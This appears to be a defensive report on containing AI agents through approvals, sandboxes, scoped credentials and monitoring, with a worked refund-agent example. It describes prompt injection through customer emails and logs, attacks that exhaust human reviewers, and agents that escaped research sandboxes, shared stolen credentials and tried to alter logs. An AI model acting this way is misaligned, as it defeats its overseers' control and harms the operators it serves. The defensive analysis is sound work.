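A person who hasn't been deceived can still stop an attack. In another incident, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code offered by an AI agent. Maintainers regularly judge code from strangers, can read it before accepting it, and lose very little by rejecting it. Anthropic's employee, by contrast, had already agreed to help a colleague.

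Approval is therefore more useful when it comes from someone other than the person who gave the instruction. If one of the shop's employees tells the agent to refund a friend's order, asking that employee to confirm the refund will not stop it. The harness should send the request to a second employee, along with the order and the customer's original email, so that the second employee does not have to rely on the first employee's description.

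### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or ignore its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

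Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The Act comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not count as high-risk.

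The experiments suggest that a company could satisfy the wording about automation bias without making oversight much more effective. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew that passing the tests did not prove the code correct, but still missed most of the hidden flaws. A company would have better evidence of effective oversight if it planted errors and recorded how many its staff caught.

### Choosing what to gate

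*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated an agent sending more and more of its actions to a reviewer who gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions, many deliberately hard to judge. A model scored each action for risk, and the riskier ones went to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

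In Turan's simulation, when the reviewer could handle 25 actions before tiring, the best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 57% through. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. The simulation shows that extra approvals can make a system less safe if each one takes attention away from the rest.

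An attacker can exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless requests succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the policy sent only 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless requests. The Singapore Consensus reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect real attackers to try to wear reviewers out in this way.

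The shop can work out which refunds are worth an employee's attention. Asking for approval pays off when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q* is the chance that the person will catch it, *L* is the loss that nobody could reverse later, and *k* is the cost of asking. Suppose that one refund claim in 20 is false, an employee catches half of the false ones, and a check takes four minutes, which costs the shop €2 in wages. Checking a €35 refund saves about €0.88 on average, so it is not worth doing. Checking a €240 refund saves €6. The check pays for itself above €80, which is a little below the shop's €100 threshold.

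Under the formula, approval is most useful for actions that are damaging and irreversible, because these have a large *L*. If the operator can make an action reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay on deletions, it may not need approval. The person should also be able to judge the action, or *q* will be close to zero. A shop employee can decide whether a €240 coffee machine deserves a refund but probably not whether a database command is safe, so the shop should block such commands or send them to someone who understands them. Requests should also be rare, because *q* falls as people see more of them.

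*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. Ambiguous and unusual steps are good candidates because they have a higher *p*. But if the agent classifies most of its work as ambiguous, confirmation requests will be frequent, and the operator would do better to give it clearer rules.

Staff time largely determines which of the refund agent's actions should need human approval. If an employee spent four minutes approving what the agent did with each of the 2,000 daily emails, the work would take 133 hours a day. The shop would need 17 full-time employees, who could answer the emails themselves. About 15 refunds a day bring the total refunded on an order above €100, and checking those takes one hour.

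For each of the 15 refunds that need approval, the harness should show the customer's email and photos, the order, the earlier refunds and the exact payment. To reduce automation bias, the harness could hide the agent's recommendation until the employee has made a first decision. The remaining 135 refunds go out without approval, within the limits that the shop's proxy enforces. An employee can review a sample of them the next day.

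The shop should also test how well the approvals work. Once a week, a manager could add a false claim to the queue, with the payment disabled, and record whether the employee rejects it. After half a year, about 26 results would give the shop a rough estimate of *q*. If the employee had rejected 6 of the 26, *q* would be about 23% and the break-even point would rise from €80 to about €173. The shop would then have to improve the checks, perhaps by showing the employee more evidence or rotating the job, or accept that the approvals on its smaller gated refunds cost more than they save.

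## How the controls are combined in deployed systems

Operators combine human approval with other controls because even an employee who checks refund claims carefully will approve some false ones. The right combination depends on what the agent needs to access and whether its users can judge its actions before it takes them.

### Three designs from one developer

Anthropic contains Claude differently in its chatbot, its coding agent and its agent for office work.

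When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chatbot, it does so in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Users need no technical knowledge, because nothing runs on their computers and they have no commands to approve. A hijacked agent would mainly threaten Anthropic's own systems and other customers' sessions. Most of Anthropic's work before launch was therefore conventional security, such as configuring networks and making internal services prove their identity to each other.

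Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine, where the project's files and tools are. A program outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, and the developer can approve exceptions. This lets the agent do unusual jobs, but a hidden instruction or a careless approval can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic considered approvals workable here because most users can read the commands and already install software from untrusted sources several times a week. Anthropic also offers a ready-made container for developers who want to leave the agent unattended. It has a tighter boundary and doesn't require approval for individual actions.

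Claude Cowork's users do general office work, and many cannot read commands. Its code runs in a virtual machine that can reach only a settings folder and the folders the user selects. The user can make a folder read-only or let the agent change files but not delete them, and a company's administrators can limit which folders employees may share. In the original version, no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so no exception could result from a persuasive email or a user's fatigue. A hijacked agent could still ruin the files in a shared folder.

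| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is isolated | Code, in a container on Anthropic's servers | Commands, through restrictions on the developer's machine | Code, in a virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What is scoped | Files from the current session only | Writing only in the project folder, and no network by default | Selected folders, and a session token with few permissions |
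| What a person decides | Which outside services to connect | Exceptions to the sandbox | Which folders and outside services to connect |
| Expertise the design assumes | None | Ability to read commands | None |

Anthropic later moved some of Cowork's connectors out of the virtual machine. These are local MCP servers, programs that link Claude to other software on the computer. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the machine updated, and some needed to connect to databases on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, so the virtual machine no longer confines them. An administrator who approves a connector has to judge it separately.

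Anthropic concludes that isolation should be stronger where users are less able to oversee the agent. But users who are able to read a command may not read it, and most testers in Anthropic's own study approved a planted dangerous command. Expertise is a reason to let users grant exceptions to the isolation, though it is weak evidence that they will do so wisely.

### OpenAI's research environment after July 2026

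OpenAI trains and tests models before they have all the safeguards of a finished product, so its research environment has to rely more on containment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI redesigned this environment on the assumption that any one workload, service or machine might be compromised.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the cluster of machines that hosts it, and further controls are meant to prevent a workload from changing its own network boundary. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service, and can use only a store of saved web pages. OpenAI says it aims to prevent any single compromise from opening a route to the internet.

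Small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. It aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detection and is building a way to stop evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond.

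These changes delayed research. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 7 August that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads had yet to move to the new environment. According to OpenAI, its largest paused training run restarted on 28 August.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring under the new arrangement flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, well inside OpenAI's target, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, described the July upgrades as insufficient. Faster detection would have made little difference, because the system failed between the alert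 and the shutdown.

In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models offline, on simulated websites and saved web pages. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into the buildings. OpenAI avoids this by disconnecting only the training workloads from the internet. But the workloads still need some internal services, and misconfigured services were among the weaknesses that OpenAI's test agents found during the September pause, according to The Tribune.

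OpenAI's customers use its models with a production harness and detailed standing instructions, rather than the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses when evaluating research models. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions of Codex, its coding tool, could cut agents' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of the level with the generic instructions.

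This is a large reduction, but "under 1% of the baseline" is a share of the baseline rate, not of all runs, and "could" suggests a favourable case. If half of all runs went out of bounds at the baseline, 1% of that would be one run in 200, or six among 1,200 agents. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. Standing instructions also don't limit what a successful attack can reach.

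### A design for Kubernetes

Many companies use Kubernetes, software that runs containers across large groups of machines, and some now let agents help operate it. Such an agent might read error logs and restart a failing service. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a way to contain these agents, on the assumption that an attacker already controls everything the agent does.

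The design has seven technical layers: identity, authorisation, sandboxing, network filtering, a gateway for tool calls, protection of secrets, and detection. Rules on approvals and budgets apply across all of them. The agent has no direct connection to the Kubernetes API server, which carries out changes to the system. Instead, the agent sends each request to the gateway, which checks the tool and its arguments. A separate tool server then submits the change with its own credential, and the API server checks the change again. The design includes both checks because the gateway has more information about the task, while the API server can stop requests that bypass the gateway.

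In production, the agent may read information and propose changes freely, since a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. The agent needs approval to change a running service directly, and each approval covers one exact request and expires. The API server rejects all deletions.

Podala Narasimha follows an attack through these layers. An attacker who controls one program writes a log entry telling any agent that reads it to cut the checkout service to zero running copies. An agent that can't change anything reads the log and passes a summary to another agent that plans repairs. If the planner still asks for zero copies, the gateway rejects the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects it. These rejections also trigger an alert.

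The sample rules in the paper are less independent than this account suggests. Both forbid reducing a service to zero copies but allow one, so a request to cut a busy shop's checkout service to a single copy would pass both, leaving human approval as the only check. The sample rule for the API server also covers the agents' identities but not those of the tool servers, which make the changes in the full design. The paper calls for rules that cover both, but an operator who copied the sample unchanged would have one automatic check on ordinary requests instead of two.

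Anthropic points out that the owner of a remote tool can change it after a customer has approved it. The gateway also addresses this problem by recording a fingerprint of each tool's description and blocking the tool if the description changes. This would catch new instructions in the description, but not a change in the tool's behavior if the description stays the same.

Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates, delays or costs, so the design is a reasoned but untested proposal. The paper suggests disabling the upper layers and testing whether each lower layer can stop an attack alone. This test would expose the gap in the sample rule.

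### Official guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, is joint advice from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering simpler alternatives, including dropping the task.

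The agencies warn against keys that never change or that several agents share. They also want systems to check permissions at every request, not only when the agent starts. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent uses a scheduling component from another company. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. Because little separates the organisation's agents, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

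Taken literally, the agencies' advice on low-risk tasks might rule out the shop's refund agent, because it reads customer records and moves money. The shop could argue that its limits keep the financial risk small, but the records would still be sensitive. Some companies already give AI systems much more access than the agencies recommend. Anthropic, for example, routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

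RAND lists more specific controls for AI systems in use, including dividing networks into segments, limiting a language model's access to internal services, and blocking suspicious incoming and outgoing traffic. For the design stage, it recommends storing logs where nobody can alter them and getting software from repositories that vet their packages.

OpenAI's experience supports the advice on logs. Its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work, although none of the attempts OpenAI found affected the logs its monitors used. The advice on repositories is more complicated, because OpenAI had provided the package server partly to keep agents from contacting public software sites directly, and the agents used that server to get out. A protective service can itself be attacked, so it needs its own limits.

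The US standards agency, NIST, is still working out how organisations should identify AI agents. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks the public, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.

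Anthropic is also undecided about whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and expects the answer may be a mixture. Podala Narasimha's design combines the two. Each token names both the user and the agent, and a tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. At the shop, an employee without permission to issue refunds could not get one issued by asking the agent.

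### When layers multiply and when they fail together

Suppose two controls each miss 10% of harmful actions. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two controls, A and B, each miss 10% of attempts to get past them. If the controls are independent, B misses 10% of what A missed, so 1% of attempts get past both. If one stolen credential opens both, any attempt that uses it to defeat A also defeats B. If all of A's misses happen this way, 10% of attempts get past both, and the second control adds nothing. If B misses half of what A missed, 5% get past both.

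Anthropic's study of planted commands is one of the few to measure this overlap. Testers refused 13.6% of the commands overall. If their misses had been independent of the automated reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, but they refused six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands that fooled the software were also more likely to fool people.

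Controls can share a weakness in several ways:

- **A credential.** Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same credential for the package server, so separate sandboxes did not keep the agents apart.
- **A location.** Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive an agent that took full control of the machine. The other four depend on that kernel and could all fail together.
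- **A component.** OpenAI's test agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. The Straits Times reports that Brotli is used by Node.js, which runs many web services, and by Envoy, a proxy. An operator that put an Envoy filter in front of a Node.js service might have had the same flaw in both.
- **An administrator.** If one person can change every control, an attacker who steals that person's password can switch them all off.

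OpenAI's argument that a group of agents facing several independent controls must get around all of them simultaneously holds only if the agents cannot keep their progress. If two independent controls each fail in 10% of attempts, an attacker who has to beat both in the same attempt needs 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can beat one and then continue from there to the next needs about 20.

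In July the agents kept their progress because the message board preserved credentials and techniques after runs ended. Wiping a sandbox after each task, replacing its credentials and removing places where agents can leave notes would force them to start again. OpenAI's continuous testing also guards against problems that build up over time, since two controls that were independent in spring may share a service by autumn.

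### How controls replace and obstruct each other

A tighter boundary can reduce the need for human attention. For example, Claude Code's sandbox removed most permission prompts. Anthropic relies more on classifiers where an operator cannot enforce a boundary.

One control can replace another only when both address the same harm. A sandbox reduces the need for human approval of file changes and network connections, but it can't establish whether a customer requesting a refund really has a broken kettle. A shop that moved to a stronger virtual machine would still need to check large refunds.

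Some controls interfere with each other. Isolating Anthropic's Cowork agent in a virtual machine hid its activity from companies' security software. Anthropic put the proxy that stops Cowork from leaking data inside the virtual machine, where the proxy can identify the agent's requests but is less independent of the agent.

Investigating an attack can also spread it. After the February phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the successful prompt in their internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might pick up the attack from there. The staff added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if this happened. A company that stores attack records where agents can search them faces the same problem.

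Separating agents also has a drawback. A planner that receives summaries instead of raw logs is harder to hijack, but it may lack a detail that the summaries left out. If a shop used one model to summarise emails and another to decide refunds, the summary might omit that the customer had described the wrong kettle, and the second model would decide without that information.

### The complete refund agent

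The shop's proxy already holds the payments credential. If order lookups and replies to customers also pass through the proxy, the sandbox needs two connections instead of four, one to the developer's inference server and one to the proxy.

| Control | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | A small model with no browser or code tool, a fresh start for each email, and at most ten steps | The harness |
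| Sandbox | A microVM with two permitted destinations | The host and the network filter |
| Scope | A ten-minute token for one order, refunds only to the original payment method and never above the price paid, and replies only to the address on the order | The proxy |
| Rate limit | Up to 20 refunds at once, refilling at ten an hour | The proxy |
| Human approval | An employee approves any refund that would take an order's total above €100 | The proxy |
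| Alert | Three refused requests stop the task and notify an employee | The proxy |

Because Cowork leaked files through its own developer's API, the shop's network filter should also restrict the connection to the inference server. The filter should attach the shop's key to each request itself, reject any other key, and permit only calls to the function that generates text.

Suppose a customer emails a shop about a broken kettle, order 1182, which cost €35. The email contains a hidden instruction to refund all the customer's past orders to a new card and send the shop's customer list to an outside address.

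1. **Before the model reads the email**, ordinary code outside the sandbox finds the order number, checks that the order belongs to the sender and creates a token for that order alone.
2. **The model** reads the email. It would probably ignore the hidden instruction, but suppose that it obeys.
3. **The scope on records** comes into play when the agent requests the customer's other orders and then the customer list. The proxy refuses both requests, because the token covers only order 1182.
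4. **The sandbox** offers no way around this. The agent has no tool for uploading files, and if a flaw in the harness let it try, the network filter would block the connection.
5. **The scope on payments** stops the agent's next request, a €35 refund to the new card. The proxy refuses because the money has to go back to the original one.
6. **The alert** follows, since this is the third refusal. The proxy cancels the token and passes the email to an employee, who can read the hidden text.

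No money has moved and no records have left the system. The rate limit and the approval threshold were not involved in stopping this attack, but they would matter in a less obvious one.

If the hidden text contained only an instruction to believe the customer, the agent might refund €35 to the original card. Every rule would allow this, and the amount is too small to need approval. The shop would lose €35 unless an employee happened to check that refund the next day. If 20 such emails arrived at once and all succeeded, they would cost the shop €700 and empty the bucket, which would alert the staff.

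The table shows that the proxy enforces the scope, the rate limit, the approvals and the alert, so one flaw in it, or one employee with its password, could disable all four. The shop wrote the proxy itself, and in Anthropic's experience custom components were more likely to fail than widely used ones.

The shop therefore needs at least one limit that does not depend on the proxy. If the payments company allows it, a different employee should set the account to pay refunds only to the original card and to stop at a daily ceiling. At an average of €40, 150 refunds come to €6,000, so a €7,000 ceiling would leave some room on a normal day. If the proxy failed completely, the shop could lose up to €7,000 a day instead of everything in the account. The payments company should also send its own alerts directly to that employee.

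The shop can check this separation with a test account by turning off the proxy's rules, resubmitting the €35 refund to the new card and seeing whether the payments company refuses it. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the proxy or the account settings.
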